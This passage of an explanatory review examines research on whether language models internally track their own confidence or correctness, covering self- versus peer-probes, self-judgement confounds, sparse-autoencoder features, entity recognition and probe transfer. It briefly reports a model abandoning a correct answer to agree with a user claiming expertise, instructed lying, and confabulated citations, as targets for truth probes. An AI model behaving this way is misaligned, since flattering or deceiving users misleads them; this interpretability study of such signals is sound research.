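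They tested three models of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on three factual question datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA without its supporting documents) and two mathematics datasets (MATH and GSM1K). For each target model, they trained a self-probe on the target's own activations and external probes on the activations of the other two models and a text-embedding model. All the probes were trained to predict whether the *target* would answer correctly, using activations from the last token of the question, before any answer. The researchers call the self-probe's advantage over the best external probe the "premium gap".

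There was no reliable gap on the full test sets. Gemma's self-probe had a small lead on factual questions, but Gemma's activations were also usually the best for predicting the other models, so they may be more informative in general. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions.

Ashuach and colleagues then scored the same probes only on questions where the target and the peer had opposite results. On factual questions, the self-probe now did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The table shows its lead in AUROC, averaged over layers, in a harder version of the test that added the larger Qwen3-32B as a peer. Seven of the nine leads on disagreements in that version were statistically significant.

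| Target model | Questions | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | all | +0.017 | +0.018 | +0.021 |
| | disagreements | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | all | +0.002 | 0.000 | −0.012 |
| | disagreements | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | all | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.007 |
| | disagreements | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 |

The paper reports the self-probe's advantage of about 5% as a share of the gap between the best peer probe's AUROC and a perfect score, not as AUROC points. For Gemma on TriviaQA, a lead of 0.034 is 6.8% of that gap, so the peer probe scored about 0.50 and the self-probe about 0.53. By the same calculation, the nine self-probes scored between roughly 0.50 and 0.57, so even the better probe was close to guessing on these questions. Comparing the probes at their best layers gives larger leads, from 0.030 to 0.081.

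The lead was near zero in the early layers and grew between about a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the model. This fits the idea that the lead depends on the model retrieving facts from memory, since early layers mostly process the wording.

The self-probe had no advantage on mathematics, even on problems where the models disagreed. It trailed the best peer probe by 0.004 to 0.011 on MATH, and usually trailed on GSM1K too. The GSM1K result is imprecise because each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems, compared with more than 2,500 on MATH. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the structure of a mathematics problem determines how hard it is, and that any capable model can detect that structure.

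### Does choosing disagreements bias the test?

Ashuach and colleagues trained the probes on all the questions and used the disagreements only for testing. In a disagreement, the target is wrong whenever the peer is right. A probe trained only on disagreements could therefore learn a signal of the peer's success and reverse it to predict the target's failures, without using any information about the target.

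The questions on which the models disagree are also unusual, often near the limit of what both models know, and the self-probe might lose less accuracy on them than the peer probes for reasons unrelated to private information. Ashuach and colleagues reply that such a shift should reduce every probe's accuracy equally, whereas the peer probes lost more.

That reply doesn't work, because selecting questions on which one model is right and the other is wrong itself lowers the peer probe's score. For example, a target's activations might contain no information about its correctness, while a peer's activations perfectly predict whether the *peer* will be right. Suppose each model is right half the time and they agree on 80% of questions. On the full set, the peer probe predicts the target's correctness with an AUROC of 0.8, and the self-probe scores 0.5. On the disagreements, the peer is right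 exactly when the target is wrong, so the peer probe ranks every pair backwards and scores 0, while the self-probe still scores 0.5. The self-probe then appears much better, even though the target's activations contain no information about its correctness.

The real peer probes were well above 0, but some seem to have fallen slightly below 0.5. The leads are only a few hundredths, so the selection could account for a good part of them.

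The penalty can't make the whole result meaningless, because it arises only if the peer's activations contain information about the peer's own success that doesn't apply equally to the target. So the result is reasonable evidence that at least some of these models carry model-specific information about whether they will get a fact right, but it doesn't show how much or which models have it. A cleaner test would train a probe on both models' activations and check, on all the questions, whether it does better than a probe trained on the peer's activations alone.

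The studies by Seo and by Xiao are consistent with this reading. Neither isolates the questions on which models differ, and on the full test sets Ashuach and colleagues also found that outside predictors do about as well as a model's own activations at predicting its correctness. The sceptics are right that most of what a typical probe detects is also available to outside predictors, so a high AUROC on an ordinary test set is almost no evidence of self-knowledge. But their experiments don't show that models have *no* private information.

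### Is private information self-knowledge?

Several studies that don't use correctness probes also report that models have some special access to themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helped predict its behaviour more than an explanation by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to how they would respond (their "policies"). But *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) found that a model could tell whether it had written a text at a high or low temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is) no better than other models could.

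A self-advantage may also come from similarity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses research in which models predicted similar models better than dissimilar ones, but predicted themselves no better than similarity would explain. The same could be true of probes. A model trained on nearly the same text as the target would lack many of the same facts, and its activations might predict the target's mistakes almost as well as the target's own activations do. The model most closely related to Qwen2.5-7B in Ashuach and colleagues' tests was Qwen3-32B, which is also much larger, so the tests can't separate the effect of relatedness from that of ability.

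In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) study models' reports about their own activations and set two conditions for calling such a report introspection. One is privileged access, meaning that nobody could produce the report from the input alone. The other is second-order computation, meaning that the report comes from a state that represents something about another of the model's states, such as "my answer was a guess".

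Singh and colleagues found that some well-known results do not meet even the condition of privileged access. In one earlier experiment, researchers labelled sentences according to a model's activations, gave the model some labelled examples, and had it label new sentences. Singh and colleagues matched or beat its accuracy with classifiers given only the input vectors, before any layer had processed them. When the labels followed an arbitrary direction in the activations, the model's accuracy dropped almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

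In another kind of experiment, models detect when a researcher has steered their activations. No text classifier could do this, since steering doesn't change the text. But Llama 3.1 70B also reported interference when the prompt told it that it was obsessed with some topic, and it couldn't reliably distinguish this from steering. It may have detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models lack the ability.

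A correctness probe that beats every peer shows something like privileged access, but not second-order computation. Suppose Gemma has memorized facts about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame well and Llama hasn't. Gemma's activations will differ from Llama's in ways that predict success, even if nothing in Gemma estimates how likely its answer is to be right. Singh and colleagues similarly point out that a model uses its activations to classify a review's sentiment, and people don't call that introspection.

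One of Ashuach and colleagues' additional tests suggests how much a model's memory for names and topics may contribute to a probe's success. They reduced each question to its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses [Concept A], [Concept B], and [Concept C]", gave this to the target model, and trained probes on the resulting activations. The rodeo question would become little more than a mention of a state, a hall of fame and a year. On the factual datasets, these probes kept between 54% and 75% of the original probes' advantage over guessing. The model was never given the actual question, so the probes can't have been detecting confidence in an answer to it. What they detected could still be specific to the model, since models differ in which names appeared most often in their training data.

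## Can confidence be told apart from correctness and familiarity?

The answers a model gets right are usually the ones it would judge correct if asked. Suppose a model gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. When later asked whether each answer is correct, it says yes to 90 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. These verdicts are its self-judgements. A probe that detected only correctness or only self-judgement would have an AUROC of 0.90 for the other. A high AUROC on the full set of answers therefore can't show which of the two a probe detects.

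The 20 answers on which correctness and self-judgement conflict can show which of the two a probe tracks. The model rejects ten right answers and endorses ten wrong ones. A probe that perfectly tracks correctness ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so its AUROC for correctness is 1. A probe that perfectly tracks self-judgement ranks every wrong answer above every right one, so its AUROC for correctness is 0.

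### Right answers that the model rejects

In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) collected conflict cases from four instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Each model made eight attempts at each of 5,549 mathematics problems and 17,856 questions about which actor played a film role. If a model got a question right on some attempts and wrong on others, Lu picked one right and one wrong answer at random and asked the model whether it believed each was correct. Pairing the answers this way meant that question difficulty could not distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

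Lu measured self-judgement as the probability of "yes" relative to "no", and kept a pair of answers only if each answer's probability was at most 0.3 or at least 0.7. The activations came from the last token of the answer, before the model had read the request to judge it.

The models differed widely in how often they endorsed their own answers. Qwen2.5 7B endorsed 93% of its right mathematics answers and 75% of its wrong ones. Llama rejected two-thirds of its right answers about films and 89% of its wrong ones. Each combination of model and subject had between 249 and 2,146 conflict cases.

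### Three directions from four averages

Let $\mu$ be the average activation for one kind of answer, with $R$ for right, $W$ for wrong, $+$ for endorsed and $-$ for rejected. A conventional contrast compares the clearest cases, the right answers that the model endorses and the wrong ones that it rejects:

$$w_{\text{mix}} = \mu_{R+} - \mu_{W-}$$

Correctness and self-judgement both change in this comparison. Lu separates them by changing one while holding the other fixed, then averaging:

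$$w_{\text{judge}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(\mu_{R+} - \mu_{R-}) + (\mu_{W+} - \mu_{W-})\bigr]$$

$$w_{\text{correct}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(\mu_{R+} - \mu_{W+}) + (\mu_{R-} - \mu_{W-})\bigr]$$

When we add these two lines, $\mu_{R-}$ and $\mu_{W+}$ cancel, leaving the conventional contrast, $\mu_{R+} - \mu_{W-}$. This contrast is therefore the sum of the self-judgement direction and the correctness direction.

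To score an answer on a direction, Lu takes the dot product of the activation and the direction, the same weighted sum that a linear probe computes. On the conventional contrast, the average lead of wrong-but-endorsed answers over right-but-rejected ones is

$$(w_{\text{judge}} + w_{\text{correct}}) \cdot (w_{\text{judge}} - w_{\text{correct}}) = \|w_{\text{judge}}\|^2 - \|w_{\text{correct}}\|^2$$

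The longer of the self-judgement and correctness directions determines whether wrong answers that the model endorsed rank above right answers that it rejected. For example, suppose activations were single numbers, averaging 10 for right and endorsed answers, 4 for right but rejected, 8 for wrong but endorsed, and 2 for wrong and rejected. The self-judgement direction (endorsed minus rejected) would be 6 and the correctness direction (right minus wrong) would be 2, so the wrong but endorsed answers would score higher on average than the right but rejected ones.

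Real activations mostly behave like this. Lu also built a direction from correctness alone, by subtracting the average activation of all wrong answers from that of all right ones. Fitting it on one subject and testing it on the other gave eight tests across the four models. In all eight, the direction tended to rank wrong answers the model had endorsed above right answers it had rejected, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874.

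The table shows each separated direction's score on the quantity it is named after, using conflict cases from the other subject. Scores are averaged over the middle-to-late layers.

| Model | Self-judgement, maths to films | Self-judgement, films to maths | Correctness, maths to films | Correctness, films to maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.750 | 0.670 | 0.300 | 0.368 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.823 | 0.572 | 0.222 | 0.434 |
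| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.708 | 0.781 | 0.286 | 0.215 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.928 | 0.776 | 0.167 | 0.441 |

The self-judgement direction always did better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction always did worse than chance, with AUROCs from 0.167 to 0.441. The change of subject isn't the main reason for these low scores, because the correctness direction also scored below 0.5 on new questions from its own subject in seven of eight cases. The exception was Llama on mathematics, at 0.693.

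### What a score below chance means

A correctness direction that scores 0.2 does carry information, but it ranks the conflict cases backwards.

Lu's algebra shows how this can happen. Subtracting $w_{\text{judge}}$ from $w_{\text{correct}}$ gives $\mu_{R-} - \mu_{W+}$, the average difference between the two kinds of conflict case. Let $a$ be the subject on which Lu fitted the directions and $b$ the subject used for testing. On the correctness direction, the average lead of right-but-rejected answers is

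$$w^a_{\text{correct}} \cdot (\mu^b_{R-} - \mu^b_{W+}) = w^a_{\text{correct}} \cdot w^b_{\text{correct}} \;-\; w^a_{\text{correct}} \cdot w^b_{\text{judge}}$$

The lead is negative when one subject's correctness direction overlaps more with the other subject's self-judgement direction than with that other subject's correctness direction. The lead is usually negative when the AUROC is below 0.5.

Lu states the same point in terms of an additive model, in which each activation is the sum of a correctness part, a self-judgement part, an interaction and noise:

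$$x = \alpha\, o\, v_{\text{correct}} + \beta\, s\, v_{\text{judge}} + \eta\, o s\, v_{\text{int}} + \epsilon$$

Here $o$ is +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and $s$ is +1 for endorsed answers and −1 for rejected ones. The interaction cancels in both averages, leaving $w_{\text{correct}} = 2\alpha v_{\text{correct}}$ and $w_{\text{judge}} = 2\beta v_{\text{judge}}$. The lead becomes

$$4\alpha_a\bigl(\alpha_b\, v^a_{\text{correct}} \cdot v^b_{\text{correct}} - \beta_b\, v^a_{\text{correct}} \cdot v^b_{\text{judge}}\bigr)$$

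The lead can be negative only if the correctness signal reverses between subjects or $v^a_{\text{correct}}$ overlaps with $v^b_{\text{judge}}$ enough for self-judgement to dominate.

Lu's analysis of all four kinds of answer (right or wrong, endorsed or rejected by the model) rules out a general reversal. With self-judgement held constant, right answers scored higher than wrong ones on the correctness direction in every test. In Llama's mathematics-to-films test, the average gap was about 0.42 standard deviations. But with correctness held constant, endorsed answers outscored rejected ones by about 1.11 standard deviations. As a result, right answers that the model rejected scored about 0.69 standard deviations below wrong answers that it endorsed.

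Lu chooses only conflict cases, which penalises any score that also tracks self-judgement, much as choosing disagreements penalised the peer probes in Ashuach and colleagues' tests. The low AUROCs therefore don't mean that the activations lack information about correctness. But the full analysis suggests that the correctness direction adds little information of its own. In six of the eight tests, the self-judgement direction tracked correctness more strongly than the correctness direction did.

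One likely reason is that Lu reduces self-judgement to yes or no, so an answer the model endorses with probability 0.99 gets the same label as one it endorses with probability 0.72. If the model endorses right answers more strongly than wrong ones, comparing right and wrong answers within the endorsed group still partly compares strong endorsement with weak endorsement. The "correctness" direction would then contain leftover self-judgement. Using the probability instead of a yes-or-no label would test this.

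### Is self-judgement the same as confidence?

Lu's findings count against the view that a correctness probe detects truth. They weakly support the estimate claim, because a measure of confidence should be high for wrong answers that the model endorses.

Still, predicting a later verdict doesn't show that the model has already reached it. The activations might contain cues, such as the answer's fluency, that the model turns into a verdict only when someone asks. Lu adjusted for two possible cues, the answer's average token probability and its length, and the gap between the two directions' AUROCs remained in all eight tests. This adjustment doesn't rule out other cues.

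The verdict could also express endorsement or commitment rather than confidence, as Lu acknowledges. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that in conversations with Qwen2.5 7B, the output of a fixed probe changed with the answer the model kept. Lu's tests on two multiple-choice sets, MMLU and TruthfulQA, raise a similar doubt. Lu inserted each answer option as though the model had chosen it, and the self-judgement direction still predicted the verdict in all 16 tests (0.544 to 0.823). Because the model had not produced these answers, the direction may track assent to a statement, whoever made it. The pattern held when the model replied with an arbitrary X or Y, so a habit of saying "yes" doesn't fully explain it.

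The sample is also narrow, containing only questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and only judgements well away from 50%. For OLMo on mathematics, just 362 of 1,584 pairs passed the filter. Because the study leaves out judgements near 50%, it can't show whether a direction distinguishes a 50% chance from a 65% one.

Lu's directions are differences between averages. A trained probe can give less weight to numbers that vary for unrelated reasons and might follow correctness better. Lu also didn't alter any activations, so the study doesn't test the use claim.

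### Separating uncertainty from error

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, did alter them. They crossed correctness with the spread of the model's answer probabilities rather than with self-judgement, and looked for individual features rather than whole directions.

A single number in an activation vector usually takes part in representing many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the vector $x$ as a much longer list of features $z$, nearly all of them zero for any one text, and then rebuilds the vector from the list:

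$$z = \sigma\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here the function $\sigma$ sets most features to zero. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input accurately with few active features, which often makes a feature correspond to one recognisable concept. Patel and colleagues used published autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The one for Llama turns the 4,096 numbers at each layer into 32,768 features.

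The researchers ran both models on half of MMLU's 14,042 test questions and calculated the entropy of the probabilities over the four options. They labelled the lowest-entropy quarter of answers confident and the highest-entropy quarter uncertain, and set aside the middle half. They linked a feature to uncertainty if it was more active on uncertain right answers than on confident right answers, and to incorrectness if it was more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right answers. They called a feature confounded if it met both criteria.

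They suppressed a feature by setting it to zero, rebuilding the vector, and adding only the resulting change to the original activation. This left everything the autoencoder had failed to capture unchanged.

| Feature group | Number found | Effect of suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | One late-layer feature alone cut accuracy by 10.2 percentage points |
| Incorrectness only | 255 | 68% of the 137 tested had almost no effect on accuracy; the average change was −0.03 points |
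| Confounded | 102 | A chosen 55, suppressed together, raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut entropy from 0.82 to 0.21 |

Gemma showed a similar pattern, though suppressing confounded features produced a smaller gain of 0.2 points. Patel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty and correctness are distinct internal phenomena, and that the three groups of features are respectively essential, inert and harmful.

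The confounded features aren't harmful as a group, and not every uncertainty feature is essential. The researchers chose the 55 confounded features because removing each one alone did not reduce accuracy on the discovery questions. When they chose features only for reducing entropy, suppressing the resulting 86 cut accuracy by 10.8 points. Of the 160 uncertainty features they tested in Llama, 63 passed the same screening as the 55, and suppressing those 63 together lowered entropy with little change in accuracy.

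Some features may be inert because they were never related to incorrectness. Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests, and a feature that passed by chance would also do nothing when suppressed. The labels also depend on the entropy cutoff. When the researchers split answers at the median entropy instead of using the highest and lowest quarters, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness-only features kept their label, and most of the others became confounded.

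The size of the differences is better evidence. Some uncertainty features differed by more than six standard deviations between confident and uncertain answers, while no incorrectness feature differed by more than 0.8 between right and wrong ones. Incorrectness-only features predicted correctness barely better than chance, whereas three confounded features from one layer reached an AUROC of 0.787. As in Lu's study, the activations seem to vary far more with the model's leaning than with whether that leaning is right.

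But uncertainty here means uncertainty in the output distribution, which the model computes from its last activation. A feature in a late layer that tracks entropy may help produce the answer. Suppressing it would then lower accuracy by removing part of the answer, even if nothing in the model uses it to estimate whether the answer is right. Patel and colleagues also note that their uncertainty features might encode question difficulty or subject.

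### Wrong answers from real associations

If a model's activations hardly distinguish confident mistakes from confident successes, correctness probes may be detecting something other than correctness. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that these probes mostly detect whether the model is recalling something about the subject.

Cheang and colleagues use the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model can use that association to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which they count as correct. It can use the same association to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is wrong and which they call an associated hallucination. If a model knows nothing about a Brenda Johnston and says she was born in Portland, that is an unassociated hallucination.

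To sort the errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the last token of the prompt and measured how much the output distribution changed. They classed an error as associated if the change exceeded the average for right answers. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

A probe on Llama's last-token activations separated right answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93, but from associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.69. The probability of the answer scored 0.86 and 0.49 on the same two tasks. The number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page, which comes from outside the model, scored about the same, with 0.87 and 0.48. Among the least viewed subjects, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 5% were right, while among the most viewed, 52% were right and 14% were associated errors.

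Training Llama to refuse had the same problem. After training on questions that had produced unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly. After training on questions that had produced associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

The cut-off makes associated errors an especially hard test. Every associated error depends on the subject's name more than the average right answer does, and so more than many individual right answers. These errors also made up only 16% of Llama's errors. Cheang and colleagues found other similarities between associated errors and right answers that don't follow directly from the sorting, such as the strength of the activations at the subject's name.

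This is a good reason to doubt that such probes detect truth, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they detect confidence. A model that strongly associates Obama with Chicago is probably confident in "Chicago", and its output probabilities were concentrated for associated errors as well as for right answers. A good measure of confidence should therefore also fail to flag those errors. But a measure of how strongly the model recalls something would fail to flag them too, and the study gives no way to tell which of the two the probes detect.

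### Recognising a name

A still simpler signal is whether the model recognises the name in the question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for this signal in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

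They scored each feature by the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did, and reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown names. They then picked the features whose lowest score across the four types of name was highest. One of these features responds to "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

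These features affect whether the model refuses to answer. Adding the unknown-name feature to the activations of the 2-billion-parameter chat model made it refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer, while adding the known-name feature reduced them slightly. The unknown-name feature also reduced attention to the name in later parts of the model, which normally use that attention to retrieve facts about the name. The additions that worked were large, about twice the length of the activation vector itself, and the effects were weaker in the larger model.

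In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. A group of "can't answer" features seems to be on by default when a user asks a question, and features for known names and answers switch it off. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replied that it had no record of him. When the researchers boosted the known-answer features, it named an apparently random sport instead.

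The mechanism misfires when a model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. Some known-name features were active, and when Anthropic's researchers suppressed them enough, Claude declined to answer. Because the name is well known but the answer is a guess, this case separates familiarity from knowledge, and the features tracked familiarity. The researchers warn that their interventions had to be strong and that they have found only part of the mechanism. For instance, boosting the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make Claude refuse the question about Michael Jordan.

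Confidence should be far lower for "Who taught Michael Jordan in third grade?" than for "Which sport did Michael Jordan play?", but a signal that depends only on the name has the same value for both. Such a signal could easily be mistaken for confidence because it is specific to the model, it predicts errors, and changing it changes refusals.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, found a similar gap between recognising names and answering reliably. The study gave four Polish models 504 questions about famous, obscure and invented people and places. Probes for familiarity worked well even on types of name they had not been trained on, with average AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.99. The familiarity signal was already at its ceiling in the smallest model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, while factual reliability changed differently with model size.

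Some evidence suggests a signal beyond name recognition. Ferrando and colleagues found another feature, at the end of the question, that separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732 in an older Gemma chat model. The model has read the whole question by that point, so the feature could in principle distinguish an easy question about Michael Jordan from a hard one. However, it also activates on sentences such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation", so it may represent the idea that nobody knows something.

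*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) places models' yes-or-no judgements about whether they know a fact in later layers than factual recall. The study scrambled the name in a question, restored the original activations one layer at a time, and measured how far the judgement recovered. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, recovery was strongest about two-thirds of the way through the layers, compared with about one-third for factual recall in earlier work. The judgement therefore seems to involve more than the initial processing of the name, although the later layers could still be turning familiarity into a yes or no.

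Lu's transfer results are harder to explain by name recognition alone. Self-judgement directions fitted on film questions predicted verdicts on mathematics with AUROCs between 0.572 and 0.781. Recognising an actor's name can't indicate which arithmetic answers a model will endorse, so whatever the directions pick up in both subjects must be more general than name recognition.

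## Does a probe measure the same thing across tasks, wordings and models?

When Lu fitted directions on one subject and tested them on another, the directions for self-judgement carried over better than those for correctness. Comparing scores between subjects also requires that a score of 0.7 for "Idaho" reflect as much confidence as a score of 0.7 for an algebra answer. This requirement is called measurement invariance, and psychologists worry about it when they translate a questionnaire or give it to a new population.

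### Equal confidence, equal scores

Let $S$ be the probe's score, $C$ the model's confidence and $G$ the group a case belongs to. The score is invariant if, for every value of the three,

$$p(S = s \mid C = c,\, G = g) = p(S = s \mid C = c)$$

A probe is invariant across groups if, once we know how confident the model is, knowing the group doesn't help us predict the probe's score. Among answers with confidence 0.5, the scores should have the same distribution whether the questions are about rodeos or algebra. Average scores may still differ between the two subjects, because the model may be less confident about algebra. The probe violates invariance if answers with equal confidence tend to score 0.7 in one subject and 0.4 in the other.

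A group can be a subject, a phrasing, an instruction in the prompt, a model family or a stage of training. One fixed probe can score questions on many subjects, but it can't score two unrelated models, because the 3,584 numbers in a Qwen2.5 7B vector don't correspond to the 4,096 in a Llama 3.1 8B vector. A researcher has to train a new probe for each model and then ask whether the two probes measure the same thing, much as a psychologist does with a questionnaire and its translation.

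Nobody can observe confidence directly, so researchers usually train a probe on one task, wording or model and use AUROC to check how well its scores separate right answers from wrong ones on another. AUROC can drop even if the probe still measures the same thing. Suppose a probe reads a model's confidence perfectly on both trivia and popular misconceptions, and that confidence is always either high or low. On trivia, the model is right on 90 of 100 high-confidence answers and 30 of 100 low-confidence ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.81. On popular misconceptions, it is right half the time at either level, so its confidence doesn't predict correctness and the AUROC is 0.5.

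Successful transfer is also ambiguous. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* trained correctness probes on each of three datasets and tested them unchanged on the other two. For Llama, the probes' accuracy was 18.9 percentage points above always guessing the more common outcome on their own dataset, and 15.2 points above it on the others. The probes for Gemma and Qwen did worse than that baseline, on average, on the other datasets. Something in Llama's activations carries over, but it could be confidence, familiarity or assent, since each can track correctness in several datasets.

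### Seven tasks, seven directions?

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case against a universal signal in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They studied whether a model's own answers were correct, which is closer to confidence than the truth of sentences someone else wrote. They trained linear probes on seven datasets: three of factual recall and reading (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD), SimpleQA's short factual questions, a set of biology questions, and two sets of arithmetic word problems. The main results are for Qwen2.5 7B, and the results for Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 4 Mini were similar.

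Probes transferred among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, but most other transfers lost a good deal of accuracy. Training on six datasets and testing on the seventh didn't solve the problem, and neither did a more complex probe made of sixteen small networks. Azizian and colleagues also tried to build a probe for each dataset by combining the directions from the other six. Even when they used the target dataset's labels to choose the best combination, it performed worse than an ordinary probe trained on that dataset.

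When a probe trained on six tasks scored answers from the seventh against a fixed cut-off, 34% of the wrong answers passed on average, but in a fifth of the tests 69% or more passed. The score is therefore not an invariant measure of *correctness*, because wrong answers score much higher in some tasks than in others. The result is harder to interpret for confidence, because the model might have been more confident in its wrong answers in those tasks.

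Azizian and colleagues explain the failures by the angle between probes. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Most pairs of probes were below 0.5, which the paper loosely calls near-orthogonal. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so even 0.3 would be a lot of overlap. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found smaller values for correctness on three multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge, MMLU biology and TruthfulQA. Across five models, no pair exceeded 0.31, and most were below 0.17 in absolute value.

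### Why the angle can mislead

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, object that the ordinary cosine counts every dimension equally, although activations hardly vary along most of them. In their data, nearly all the variation lay along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. They weight the comparison by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

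This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and it can differ greatly from the ordinary cosine. For example, if the activations consist of two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 100 and 1, probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they look almost opposite. But their scores correlate at 0.83, because the first number accounts for most of the variation in both.

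For Ying and colleagues' probes, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. Part of that success follows from the setup, because each probe was nearly perfect on its own dataset, so a probe trained on another dataset could do well there only if its scores correlated with the local probe's. Still, the objection is right that low cosines are weak evidence that two probes measure different things. The failed transfers that Azizian and colleagues found are much better evidence.

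Ying and colleagues probed Llama 3.3 70B for truth rather than confidence, using true and false statements of five kinds, which they call definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four but failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on two types of lie. In one, the model gave up its earlier answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the model was instructed to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the instruction.

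A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one, including the lies. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist alongside specific ones, and that a probe trained on a single domain may fail to find them.

I don't think training a probe on several domains together can establish that it measures the same thing in each. Suppose one number in the activations separates right from wrong answers in geography and stays constant in sports, while another does the reverse. A probe that adds the two works in both domains, although they share no signal. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility to explain why steering along the general direction slightly worsened the model's preference for correct answers. Testing the probe on a domain left out of training is fairer, because the probe can't have learned a signal specific to that domain. Azizian and colleagues'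 probes lost accuracy on this test.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that probes transfer between similar tasks but fail to transfer between some dissimilar ones. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* also found that probes transfer between datasets that need similar reasoning. A given score may therefore be roughly comparable between two sets of trivia questions, but it may not be comparable between trivia and algebra.

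### Rewording a statement

Changing the wording but not the facts is a cleaner test than changing the subject, because every version requires the same knowledge. Most of these studies again concern whether a statement is true.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama 2 7B and succeeded on all six for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Probes for Llama 3.1 8B also transferred to pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". The standard for success was low, since any AUROC above 0.5 (chance level) counted.

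Bao and colleagues also ran a test closer to the question of confidence. They sampled twenty answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of a set of trivia questions and scored them with a probe trained only on plain statements. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct, compared with 55% overall. This means it rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones. The probe therefore transferred from other people's sentences to the model's own answers, but it still accepted most of the wrong ones. Bao and colleagues doubt that their probes measure truth itself, and suggest that they measure a mixture of truth and what people widely believe.

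Whether a probe still works on negated sentences also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France." At layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on new sentences of that form but ranked true and false negated sentences in almost exactly the wrong order, with an AUROC close to 0. By the middle layers, they worked on both. The early-layer probes seem to detect whether the city and the country go together, which matches truth only when the sentence isn't negated.

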